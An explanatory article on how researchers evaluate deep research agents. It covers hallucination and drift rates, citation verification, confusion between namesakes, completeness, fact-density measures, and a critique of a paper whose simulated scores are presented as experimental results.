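# Evaluating deep research agents: fact density, source verification, subject matching and report completeness

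## What research agents do and how their reports go wrong

A deep research agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that searches the web over many steps, reads pages and writes a long report with citations. Google launched one in late 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI soon had their own. People use them for literature surveys, business reports and policy proposals, which can take a human expert hours.

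Researchers who evaluate these agents mostly score the reports. They count the facts in a report, check whether the cited pages support them, check whether the facts concern the right person or organisation, and look for missing information. Each task has its own measures because a report can do well on one and poorly on another.

In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) classify a question as "deep" if an ideal human expert would need more than ten minutes to answer it. They later estimate that a typical task needs at least 20 paragraphs of source material and at least ten search queries. Whether a task is deep depends on what is already online. For example, listing every Oscar-winning film adapted from a book by a woman takes deep research unless someone has already published that list.

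### From question to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to a model with three tools. The search tool sends a query to a search engine and returns the top results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (the line or two of text under a link). The fetch tool returns the text of the page at a given address. The stop tool ends the search. At each step, the model chooses its next action based on the question and the results of earlier steps.

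Suppose the question is whether a small airport measurably helps the region around it. The agent might search for economic impact studies, fetch two of them, come across the name of a comparable airport and search for that. The material piles up in an evidence pool, *D*. After the agent stops, the model writes the report *r* from the question *q* and the pool:

*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

Yu and colleagues then want the report to have three properties, which are grounding, *G*(*r*, *D*), consistency across sources, *C*(*r*, *D*), and completeness, *U*(*r*, *q*). Grounding and consistency compare the report *r* with the evidence pool *D*, while completeness compares it with the question *q*. None of the three compares the report with the world or checks whether the pages in the pool belong there. An agent that collects pages about a namesake and summarises them faithfully will produce a well-grounded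 report about the wrong person.

Real systems often split the work among several agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe a common arrangement in open-source systems: a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns these summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. They compare this to a game of telephone, since a fact may pass through two agents before the orchestrator puts it in the report. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, they found mistakes in only 3.8% of the snippets from single pages but in 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the researcher's notes. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports began with the orchestrator. Presumably many of the mistakes in the notes never reached the final text.

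### Why a report has no answer key

A script can mark a short answer, such as the year a treaty took effect, by comparing it with the right one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, use the name "deep search" only for tasks like this, where success means finding one fact. An open research question has no single correct answer or route to one. Two competent analysts would write different reports on the airport, and both might deserve full marks. So the team marks reports against a rubric, a list of criteria that is often weighted. Theirs averages about 105 yes-or-no checkpoints per task, which an agent can meet in any order and in any wording.

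Cited pages may also have changed, redirected, disappeared or become blocked by the time someone re-checks a report, as *LongSearchEval* (2026) notes. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites two older studies of scholarly publishing, one from 2014 in which a fifth of links had rotted and one from 2016 in which more than three quarters of references led to content that had changed since the citation. A claim that was well supported when the agent wrote it can therefore look unsupported months later. *ScholarGym* (2026) discusses the resulting "reproducibility gap", in which it is hard to tell whether scores changed because of the agents or the web.

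*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) found that enlarging the collection an agent searches could also change its answers to individual questions, even when average quality barely changed. Some of these changes are due to chance, so their frequency has to be compared with how often the agent's answers change when it is rerun with nothing changed.

The errors are also small, usually one sentence or less. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked citations sentence by sentence in reports from 14 models. With GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 93.7% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 47.7% of checks. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably be reassured.

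### What goes wrong, and how often

Yu and colleagues ran two research systems on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of PhD-level questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Open Deep Research used GPT-5, and Step Deep Research used Step-3.5-Flash. The team read a sample of the agents' logs to identify the types of error, then had GPT-5 label the rest. In this role GPT-5 acted as a judge, a language model that scores a report or decides whether a source supports a claim.

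The labels cover three faults, and one report can have several. "Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias" applies when sources disagree and the report follows one without comment. "Synthesis hallucination" is content the retrieved pages do not support, often written to fill a section the task required. "Goal drifting" means the report strays from the question or does not follow the user's instructions.

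| Reports out of 100 | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 44 | 13 |
| Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias | 10 | 23 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drifting | 51 | 7 |
| More than one of these | 21 | 22 |

The two columns are nearly opposite. Step Deep Research does much better on drift but much worse on invented content, so testing for only one of these faults would determine which system looked better. The two systems were much closer on DeepResearch Bench's own quality score, which rates a report against an existing one, at 0.536 and 0.480. In 30 of the 33 reports that neglected a contradiction, the judge also found another fault.

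These figures need some care because the systems differ in both software and underlying model, so the table doesn't show which one causes the difference. GPT-5 also judged a system that runs on GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages will go out of date sooner than the categories.

One of the airport reports illustrates the labels. The task was to find evidence for or against the idea that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has measurable effects on its region. For Rapid City's airport, the report gave direct spending of $153 million, although a search result had listed $295 million, and did not explain the difference. It quoted two ratios for jobs per departing seat, 0.0114 and 0.005, but then credited 500,000 seats with 1,560 jobs, when those ratios would give 5,700 or 2,500. It also attributed 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages to a study of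 Dane County's airport that the agent had never managed to open. The judge found no drift, since the report stayed on its question throughout.

A larger survey also found fabrication among the most common failures. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Fabricated content made up 18.95% of all failures, too little information-gathering 16.30%, misunderstood requirements 10.55% and missing verification 8.72%. These are shares of failures, whereas Yu and colleagues counted reports, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

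Agents can make many faulty steps and still reach the right answer. On GAIA, a set of short-answer tasks, Yu and colleagues found faults in 3,145 of 4,362 steps, mostly a poor choice of tool, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, a harder set, only a quarter of the steps were faulty, but accuracy was 17%. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, annotated 2,790 runs and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones. Often the agent had adopted an unsupported claim early and then reused it as if it were established.

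### Why the checks are separate jobs

The airport report would score very well on a count of facts, because every job total and dollar figure is a specific, checkable statement, and the invented ones count as much as the rest. A grader would have to open the cited pages to find the figures from studies the agent never read.

Checking claims against their sources can also miss errors. If a page does give $153 million for Rapid City, the claim will pass a check against that page, and only a second source will reveal the conflict. A fact about the wrong person can pass in the same way. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collects 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries, and shows that language models can combine true statements about several namesakes into one false biography, in which every sentence may match its source. Yu and colleagues' categories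 don't include this error (drift is the closest), which is one reason to test for it separately.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because there is no sentence to check. They can start when an agent skips necessary searches, and the resulting report could still be accurate in every line. Java and colleagues worked out the smallest set of searches each task required, and found that OpenAI's agent covered 66.0% of them, Perplexity's 52.0% and Google's 46.8%.

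*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that an agent can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. Zhan and colleagues scored six agents on 100 queries, most of them chosen because they tend to provoke errors, so the error rates are high. Perplexity's agent fabricated the smallest share of its claims (9.8%). OpenAI's agent fabricated 14.6%, but it attributed the smallest share to the wrong source (7.5%) and neglected only 4.2% of the user's restrictions. Salesforce's agent fabricated only 10.6% of its claims, but it misattributed 21.4% and neglected 28.5% of the restrictions. No agent did best on every measure, and Zhan and colleagues report the scores separately.

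### Claims, citations and three ratios

Most of these measures start by splitting the report into claims, which some papers call atomic facts. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own. "She joined the firm in 2016 and became its head in 2021" contains two claims, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

Reports do not always make clear which statements a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues count a link at the end of a passage as a citation for all the uncited sentences before it. Under a stricter rule, the same report would have fewer cited claims, so two studies may score it differently even if they judge the sources the same way.

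Precision is the share of what the agent reported that is right. Recall is the share of what it should have reported that it did report. Say that twelve films meet a set of conditions, and a report lists eight films, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/12, or 0.5. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A report that correctly named only one of the twelve films would have perfect precision but an F1 of about 0.15. On Java and colleagues' benchmark of 100 tasks, the best agent reached an F1 of 0.55. They could calculate F1 because they had built tasks with known answers. For most open questions, nobody has the full list of answers, so someone has to decide what a complete report should contain before recall can be calculated.

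### An invented report to score

The measures are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same report. The example used here is an invented 2,000-word report, written in response to a request for a profile of Maria Lopez, the fictional head of a battery firm.

A program that extracts claims finds 24 in it. Four repeat earlier ones in other words, which leaves 20 distinct claims. Of those 20:

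- 12 carry a citation, and the cited page supports them
- 4 carry a citation, but the cited page does not support them
- 4 carry no citation

Two of the 12 supported claims concern a different Maria Lopez. The cited pages back them fully, but they are about someone else.

Before anyone read the report, an expert had also listed ten things that a good profile of Lopez should cover. The report covers six of them, partly covers two and misses two.

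## Four proposed measures and the simulated results reported for them

In *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026), independent researcher Chin describes a research agent called InfoMiner and compares it with three alternatives on four measures. InfoMiner scores highest on all four, but the scores come from a simulation of how Chin expected the systems to perform, not from measuring reports the systems wrote.

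The four measures are:

- fact density, the number of verifiable facts per 1,000 words of report
- subject matching precision (Chin calls it subject matching accuracy), the share of extracted facts that concern the person, organisation or topic asked about
- verification confidence, the average score from 0 to 1 that facts receive after a comparison of several sources
- report completeness, the share of listed requirements that the report meets, with half credit for those it partly meets

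### How InfoMiner works

Chin says that most research agents search first and then summarise what they find. InfoMiner starts by writing three to five hypotheses about the answer, each with a reason for believing it, a way to check it and the expected results. For a query about the carmaker BYD, one hypothesis was that its main advantage in electric vehicles is vertical integration, meaning that it makes many of its own parts. Chin argues that a hypothesis is more useful than a list of sub-questions because it also specifies what evidence would confirm or refute it.

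InfoMiner works in eight stages. It interprets the query, writes the hypotheses and plans searches to test each one. It then runs the searches, discards pages that seem to be about another subject, and extracts facts from the rest. In the sixth stage it compares sources, infers further facts and looks for gaps. It then writes the report, with a table of which requirements it has covered, and stores the report and the working material. If it finds an important gap in the sixth stage, it goes back to searching with up to four extra queries. In the test configuration it could do this twice.

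Chin writes that no commercial system looks for gaps in this way, but Google had already advertised the feature. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced a new version of Google's agent that "identifies knowledge gaps, and searches again". A product announcement is weak evidence of how well the feature works, but it casts doubt on Chin's claim.

### The test and its scores

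The test has 50 queries, ten each on companies, people, technology trends, industries and policy. For each query, experts in the field listed what a report should cover. InfoMiner used GPT-4o as its main language model.

Chin chose three baselines. Direct search retrieves documents once and summarises them. Search plus reasoning adds fact extraction and inference, but has no hypotheses and does not go back to fill gaps. The third is Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent.

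| Simulated scores | Direct search | Search plus reasoning | Gemini Deep Research | InfoMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact density | 8.2 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Subject matching precision | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Verification confidence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Report completeness | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Just before the results, Chin says they come from "simulation data derived from the system's design parameters and expected performance characteristics". The abstract leaves this out, and both it and the conclusion present the improvements as experimental results. Anyone who read only the abstract would take the 0.90 for subject matching as a test result. The list of limitations includes the small number of queries but not the simulation.

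### What the simulation assumed

For fact density, Chin assumed that hypotheses would improve fact extraction, although the test was meant to find out whether they do. Assuming a 23% improvement on a baseline of 8.2 gives 10.1, regardless of how the system would actually have performed.

The subject matching figure of 0.90 comes from the filter's "expected precision" and its threshold, the relevance score below which InfoMiner discards a page. The threshold alone cannot determine precision, which also depends on how many namesakes the search returns and how well the scores separate them from the right person. So the figure must come mostly from the expected precision, which is almost the same quantity as the result.

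The simulated result for verification confidence also depends on an assumption. InfoMiner calculates its confidence in a fact by dividing the number of sources that confirm it by the number that address it, and Chin simulated this using "assumed source reliability distributions". If sources are assumed to confirm facts 92% of the time on average, the average confidence will be 0.92. Chin does not give the distributions, so readers cannot tell how close the actual assumption was to 92%.

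Completeness has the largest relative gain of the four measures (38.7% over direct search), but Chin gives no basis for the completeness results. Chin does explain the response times, which are estimates based on the usual delays of language models and search services.

Chin also does not explain where the baselines' scores came from. The confidence scores are especially puzzling because another table in the paper lists direct search and Gemini Deep Research as systems that do not quantify confidence. Their scores of 0.71 and 0.76 would have required a separate check of their facts. Gemini also scores below search plus reasoning on every measure, which would be surprising for a commercial agent if the scores came from actual tests.

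Measuring it would have been fairly cheap. In the documentation for its *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, Google estimates that a typical task costs $1 to $3 and that most tasks should finish within 20 minutes. At those prices, all 50 queries would cost about $50 to $150, plus the work of scoring the reports. Chin mentions preliminary tests on a smaller set of queries and says the simulated results are consistent with them. The paper includes no scores from those tests, though even a few would have been better evidence than the table.

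### How this differs from an ordinary simulation study

Simulation is a standard research method in statistics. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers generate artificial data, run the method on them, and compare its results with the true values they built into the data. Researchers should explain how they generated the data, repeat the simulation enough times, report the remaining uncertainty and publish the code. Chin reports neither the uncertainty nor the parameters used to generate the data. Of the 100 articles with simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 97 had generated data from a parametric model, and 91 of those gave the parameters.

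The more serious difference is that Chin does not describe running InfoMiner on artificial data. In a proper simulation, all four systems might have searched a set of invented web pages, with known facts and several people who share a name, and a script could have counted their mistakes. InfoMiner might have lost that comparison, but it could hardly lose one in which its expected advantage was an input.

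Even proper simulations can mislead, as Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) showed in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a prediction method that they did not expect to improve on an established one. Under a simulation plan written in advance, the two methods performed almost identically. They then made the new method look superior by adjusting the artificial data until it did better in some conditions, removing its closest competitor and selectively reporting favourable results. They stress that researchers can do such things without intending to mislead. The faults they list include describing vaguely how the data were generated and failing to report uncertainty, and both apply to InfoMiner's results.

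### How the gains compare with measured ones

In Chin's simulation, filling gaps raises completeness from 0.75 to 0.86, and the whole system scores 24 points higher on completeness than direct search. Researchers who tested similar ideas on real reports found smaller gains.

Wonnink (2026) tested an agent called HERO on 20 queries in a master's thesis, *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, with and without a stage that identifies gaps and searches again. Its reports contained 66.0% of the expected key points with the extra stage and 62.4% without it. Scores varied between queries with standard deviations of 16.7 and 21.0 points, so the difference of 3.6 points could easily be due to chance. Chin's table includes no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell how much the results would vary between queries.

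Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested the use of hypotheses in *Explore Before Committing*. Their agent proposes up to five hypotheses, investigates each in a separate search and then compares the evidence. In each comparison, all methods used the same tools and underlying model. On ResearchRubrics, a set of open research tasks with rubrics, the agent scored between 0.9 and 4.9 points higher than a single search, depending on the model. Some of that gain came from doing more searching. The agent scored only 0.5 to 2.3 points higher than a method that ran five ordinary searches and kept the answer in which it was most confident.

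Hypotheses helped much more on questions with short, hard-to-find answers. On a subset of BrowseComp, one model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 60.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agent no longer committing early to a wrong lead. These studies make a 24-point gain in completeness look optimistic, but they don't rule it out, because their tasks, models and scoring all differ from Chin's.

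### Where the figures disagree

The abstract gives InfoMiner's improvement in fact density as 22.4%. Going from 8.2 to 10.1 is a rise of 23.2%:

(10.1 − 8.2) / 8.2 = 0.232

Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of 8.24 and 10.09 would give 22.4%. The percentages for the other three measures match the table.

The paper gives two different figures for the time gap-filling takes. In a breakdown by stage, it takes 15.8 seconds, or 7.8% of the total time. In a comparison of InfoMiner with and without gap-filling, it raises the time per query from 2.6 to 3.4 minutes, an increase of 48 seconds, or 30.8%. Perhaps the breakdown counts the extra searches under the main search stage, but the paper does not say so. Its conclusion uses the smaller figure, describing a 14.7% gain in completeness for 7.8% more computation.

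The same comparison is also a problem for the main argument, because without gap-filling, InfoMiner's fact density is 9.2, below the 9.5 for search plus reasoning, a baseline with no hypotheses. Yet Chin says the density figures are based on the expected benefit of hypotheses. Even if the numbers were right, they would suggest that most of the advantage over direct search came from fact extraction and extra searching.

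### The expert ratings and case studies

Some of the results seem to involve real people. Chin describes a study in which 15 experts from finance, technology and policy each rated ten reports without knowing which system had written them. InfoMiner averaged 4.2 out of 5 overall, and the baselines averaged between 3.1 and 3.5. In another exercise, which covered 20 of the queries, experts checked facts that InfoMiner had inferred from other facts. Precision was 0.78 without confidence scores and 0.85 when InfoMiner used them to drop weak inferences, while recall fell from 0.72 to 0.70.

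It is unclear whether any of this happened as described. Chin's notice about simulation covers the results section, where both exercises appear. But expert ratings are not among the estimates the notice explains, and the acknowledgments thank the experts who took part. If experts did rate reports from all four systems, those reports existed, and Chin could have counted their facts and checked their coverage directly.

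Five case studies follow in a separate section, which the notice does not mention.

| Case study | Verified facts | Average confidence | Coverage | Expert rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD | 47 | 0.91 | 85% | 4.6 |
| Elon Musk | 52 | 0.88 | 82% | 4.4 |
| AI agents | 38 | 0.90 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Renewable energy in China | 55 | 0.89 | 82% | 4.4 |
| US-China competition and chip supply | 61 | 0.85 | 78% | 4.4 |

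The five reports contain 253 facts, or 50.6 per report, with an average rating of 4.46. No baseline system answered the same five queries, so the case studies cannot show that InfoMiner is better than the alternatives. The paper also omits the length of the reports, so readers cannot calculate their fact density.

The coverage column seems to use a different rule from the main results. InfoMiner fully covered 85% of the requirements for BYD and partly covered another 12%. With half credit for partial coverage, its score would be 91%, but the table has 85%. The case studies' average of 83.4% is therefore probably not comparable with the 0.86 in the simulation.

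### Using the definitions without the numbers

None of these problems makes the four measures less useful. Anyone with a set of reports could calculate them.

The definitions need more detail before two evaluators could expect to get the same score. Chin does not specify how to divide a sentence into facts, or whether a "verifiable" fact is one that someone could check or one that someone has checked. An unsupported claim about a company's revenue would count under the looser reading but not the stricter one.

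Evaluators would also have to decide who does the scoring. InfoMiner removes facts that its own filter marks as irrelevant, so if the same filter measured subject matching, any facts about a namesake that it had missed would count as correct. InfoMiner's average confidence would rise if it discarded doubtful facts before taking the average. Completeness has a firmer basis because experts write the requirements, but InfoMiner itself checks whether its report meets them. For a fair comparison, someone else would have to check every system's report in the same way.

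## Extracting facts from a report and counting them by length

As a formula, with repeated claims counted only once, fact density is:

fact density = 1,000 × distinct claims / words

A word processor can count a report's words, but counting its claims takes a language model and several steps, and researchers follow different rules at nearly every step.

### From sentences to claims

The model first splits compound sentences such as "She joined the firm in 2016 and became its head in 2021". If it leaves one unsplit, a checker may accept the whole sentence when the evidence supports only half of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among the recurring errors of its own system.

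Each claim then has to make sense by itself. A checker who sees only "she became its head in 2021" cannot look it up, so the model replaces "she" with "Maria Lopez" and "its" with the name of the firm. Researchers disagree about how much more context to restore. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a program that adds whatever the user's question implies. If the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer mentions that John has called for peace, Claimify may produce "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark the added words as inferred and so less reliable than the text itself. The prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) allows the model to replace pronouns but not to add anything the paragraph leaves unstated, so the claim would not mention the Middle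 East.

The model also has to discard text that makes no factual claim, such as headings, opinions and sentences announcing what comes next. The rules for this also differ. DeMarco (2026), in *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG*, told the model to leave out hedged statements, anecdotes and descriptions of method. The prompt in *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text, defines claims to include hypotheses. "Lopez may open a factory in Spain" would probably count as a claim under VeriFact's rule but not under DeMarco's.

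These steps don't check whether a claim is true. The sample text in *VeriFact*'s prompt has Einstein winning the Nobel Prize in 1968, 13 years after his death, and the model has to accept this as written. *FactReasoner* also forbids the model to correct mistakes. An extractor that corrected them would hide errors that a checker is meant to find.

Finally, the model merges duplicates. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo, who played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. The paper's program attaches the club to each trophy, so it extracts four units from a sentence with three pieces of information. Counting the repeated unit once brings the total back to three.

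The program found 24 claims in the invented 2,000-word report on Maria Lopez, or 12 per 1,000 words. Four repeated earlier claims, so the fact density is 10 distinct claims per 1,000 words.

### One sentence, one claim or three

Most programs that extract facts from text descend from FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023). FActScore splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a source supports. These sentences often lose the context a checker needs, as Liu and colleagues explain in their history of the method. SAFE (2024) therefore added a separate step to resolve pronouns and vague references. VeriScore (2024) splits the text and restores the context in a single step, and it keeps times and places attached to the claims they limit. RefChecker (2024) reduces the text to triples of subject, relation and object.

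Liu and colleagues compare some of these rules on a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments.

| Program | What it extracts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | The whole sentence as one claim | 1 |
| RefChecker | The population; the year of the figure; the exclusion of overseas departments | 3 |
| TriQua | The population, with the year and the exclusion attached as qualifiers | 1 claim or 3 units |

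The sentence has 13 words. Its density is about 77 claims per 1,000 words under VeriScore's rule and 231 under RefChecker's, although the information is the same.

*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the rule for splitting sentences into claims also affects accuracy scores. If the population is right but the year is wrong, VeriScore's single claim fails and the sentence scores zero. With three separate claims, the sentence scores two out of three.

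### How far the counts differ

Liu and colleagues ran each of three programs on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and 200 long answers written by GPT-4 on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. All three used the same underlying model, so the differences in their results come from the instructions and the form of the output.

| Claims extracted | 157 biographies | 200 long answers |
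|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 3,253 | 5,198 |
| VeriScore | 3,567 | 10,686 |
| TriQua, whole claims | 3,565 | 10,032 |
| TriQua, units before merging | 5,622 | 15,216 |

The counts of whole claims were within 10% of each other on the biographies, but VeriScore found more than twice as many claims as RefChecker on the long answers. Biographies consist largely of simple facts about dates, places and jobs, which fit into triples more easily than claims about abstract subjects do. Two judge models classified 7% to 9% of RefChecker's claims from the long answers as misrepresenting the text, compared with 3% to 4% of VeriScore's and about 2% of TriQua's.

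A twofold difference is far larger than InfoMiner's 23% lead over direct search in Chin's simulation. Comparing fact densities across papers is therefore of little use unless the papers used the same extractor on similar texts.

Accuracy scores depend less on the choice of extractor than density does. On the biographies, scores from all three programs correlated at 0.88 to 0.89 with scores based on human annotation, even though TriQua scores finer units than the other two. Splitting claims more finely increases both the number of supported claims and the total number of claims, so much of the effect on accuracy cancels out. It still raises density, because the number of facts grows while the length of the text stays the same.

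### How researchers came to divide facts by length

Counting facts by length predates today's language models. Horn, Zhila and colleagues (2013), in *Using Factual Density to Measure Informativeness of Web Documents*, credit the idea to Lex and colleagues, who had used it a year earlier to identify the articles that Wikipedia's editors considered best. Horn and colleagues wanted to know whether it also worked on ordinary web pages, including adverts, menus and strings of keywords.

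In one study, 13 native speakers judged how informative 50 randomly chosen short Spanish texts were. Each question showed four texts, and the annotator chose the most and the least informative. A program then counted each text's facts by looking for a verb phrase between two noun phrases, as in "Mozart was born in Salzburg", and divided the count by its number of characters.

The annotators' ranking and the density ranking correlated at about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Seven texts tied for last place on density, presumably because the program found no facts in them, yet the annotators ranked two of them in the middle. The team kept all the texts between 500 and 700 characters long because they worried that annotators would rate longer ones as more informative. The results therefore don't show whether density works when texts differ in length.

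Lioma, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to web search in *A Study of Factuality, Objectivity and Relevance* (2016). They trained a classifier to recognise high-quality Wikipedia articles from their word count, fact count, fact density and some of the facts themselves. When they used its output to help rank search results, precision rose by more than 10% over strong baselines, mostly on unedited web pages. The classifier combined all these features, so it is hard to tell how much fact density contributed.

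Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *OmniThink*, applied the idea to articles written by AI. They had noticed that an article about AlphaFold, produced by an earlier writing system called STORM, kept repeating that DeepMind had developed it. Their measure, knowledge density, gives no credit for repeats:

KD = (*U*(*k*₁) + *U*(*k*₂) + … + *U*(*k*ₙ)) / *L*

Here *k*₁ to *k*ₙ are the claims in the article, *U* is 1 for a unique claim and 0 for a repeat, and *L* is the length of the text. GPT-4o split the articles into claims using FActScore's method and then merged the duplicates.

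Xi and colleagues compared five writing systems on 100 topics. The choice of model affected density far more than the choice of system did. With GPT-4o as the writer, their own system, OmniThink, had the highest density (22.31), but a basic system that retrieved pages and wrote from them reached 22.11. With Qwen-Plus, all five systems scored between 10.3 and 11.7.

Density also had little relation to some of the other scores. With GPT-4o, a system called oRAG wrote slightly denser articles than STORM (19.70 against 19.33), but they scored 2.38 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.34 for STORM's. An article can apparently be dense with facts that have little to do with its topic.

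*LLM×MapReduce-V2* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar term "claim density" for the number of unique claims divided by the number extracted before merging. This measures how little a text repeats itself, not how many facts it contains for its length. The invented report would score 20/24, or 83%, whether it ran to 2,000 words or 20,000.

Wang and colleagues tested four ways of writing academic surveys on 20 topics:

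| | Unique claims | Claim density |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the papers directly | 79 | 75% |
| Model that first wrote an outline | 135 | 73% |
| AutoSurvey | 423 | 32% |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 475 | 52% |

Judging from AutoSurvey's figures, the model extracted roughly 1,300 claims per survey, about two thirds of which were repeats. The surveys by the model that simply read the papers had the highest density, but AutoSurvey's contained more than five times as many different claims, a difference that density alone would not have shown.

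### Do readers prefer denser text?

Xi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o a list of 50 facts and asking for a 500-word article based on them. They then cut the list to 40, 30 and 20 facts while keeping the article length at 500 words. Three volunteers and three language models scored the articles.

| Facts in 500 words | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
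| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The scores look like average ranks from 1 to 4, though Xi and colleagues do not explain the scale. Scores in every column rise with the number of facts. The people and the models also agree closely, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models in place of human readers.

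The experiment has other limits besides the small number of people. GPT-4o had to stretch 20 facts over the same 500 words as 50, so the sparser articles were bound to contain more padding. The evaluators may have disliked the padding more than they valued the extra facts, and a 200-word article with the same 20 facts might have done well. The experiment also didn't test any article as sparse as the Lopez report, since even the sparsest had 40 facts per 1,000 words, four times the report's density. The preference for denser articles might disappear at some higher density, when an article turns into a list. Because the team supplied the facts, the experiment could not show whether readers would still prefer a dense article if some of its facts were invented.

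People may also disagree about which texts are dense. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked professional copy-editors to mark passages with various faults, including having little substance for their length. Agreement on this fault was 0.55 on one statistic but only 0.17 on another, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Shaib and colleagues prefer the first statistic because the copy-editors used the labels at different rates. On either figure, human judgments of density are a fairly rough standard for testing an automatic measure.

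### Counting citations instead

Citations are easier to count than claims because a program can find them without interpreting the text. Citation density is the number of citations per 1,000 words.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) used it to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's language model Grok writes. The study matched 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with the Grokipedia articles of the same titles.

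| Average per article | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations | 337 | 258 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Standard deviation of density | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Grokipedia's articles are longer than Wikipedia's and have fewer citations. Their citation density is also much more uniform, with about 21 more citations for every additional 1,000 words. Wikipedia's citation density varies widely between articles, perhaps because different groups of editors work on them.

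These numbers also depend on counting rules. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted a Wikipedia footnote with three sources as three citations, whereas Grokipedia's footnotes have one source each. Counting footnotes instead would have narrowed the gap. The word counts are approximate because they include some tables and formatting.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn that citation density does not show whether the sources support the claims. It also counts a forum post the same as a journal article. This matters when comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia, because the share of citations to user-generated content is 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia, while the share to academic sources is 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia.

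In the Lopez report, 16 of the 20 distinct claims have a citation. If each of those has only one, the citation density is 8 per 1,000 words. Four of the citations lead to pages that do not support the claim, but they count toward the density as much as the other 12. To exclude them, evaluators would have to open the pages, as they do when counting effective citations.

Length also affects citation density. On Wikipedia, the number of citations grows more slowly than article length, and estimates by Mehdizadeh and colleagues imply that an article twice as long has a citation density about 7% lower. The effect on fact density can be much larger.

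### Why longer documents score lower

DeMarco wanted search systems for medical questions to favour passages dense with evidence. The study began with 600 abstracts, 200 each from Cochrane reviews (which pool the results of earlier trials), randomised trials and the general medical literature. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and scored each from 0.2 to 1. A document's density was the sum of these scores divided by its word count.

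The scores measure how specific a claim is. In DeMarco's examples, "Good nutrition supports overall wellness" gets 0.2, while a statement that a 2021 trial found 45% efficacy gets 1. The paper's abstract calls these claims "verified", but the scoring doesn't compare claims with sources, and DeMarco later explains that a claim can score 1 and still be false.

Raw density had a correlation of −0.86 with document length, so length accounted for about 75% of the variation in the scores. The shortest documents, up to 288 words, averaged about 115 points per 1,000 words, while those over 500 words averaged 15. DeMarco concluded that the formula mostly measured brevity.

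There are at least two possible reasons. Longer documents may spend more of their words on explanation and repetition, which is roughly DeMarco's view. The model may also miss more claims in longer documents, which would produce the same pattern even if long and short documents were equally dense. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. One test of the second would be to cut long documents into short pieces, extract the claims from each piece and compare the total with the number extracted from the whole document.

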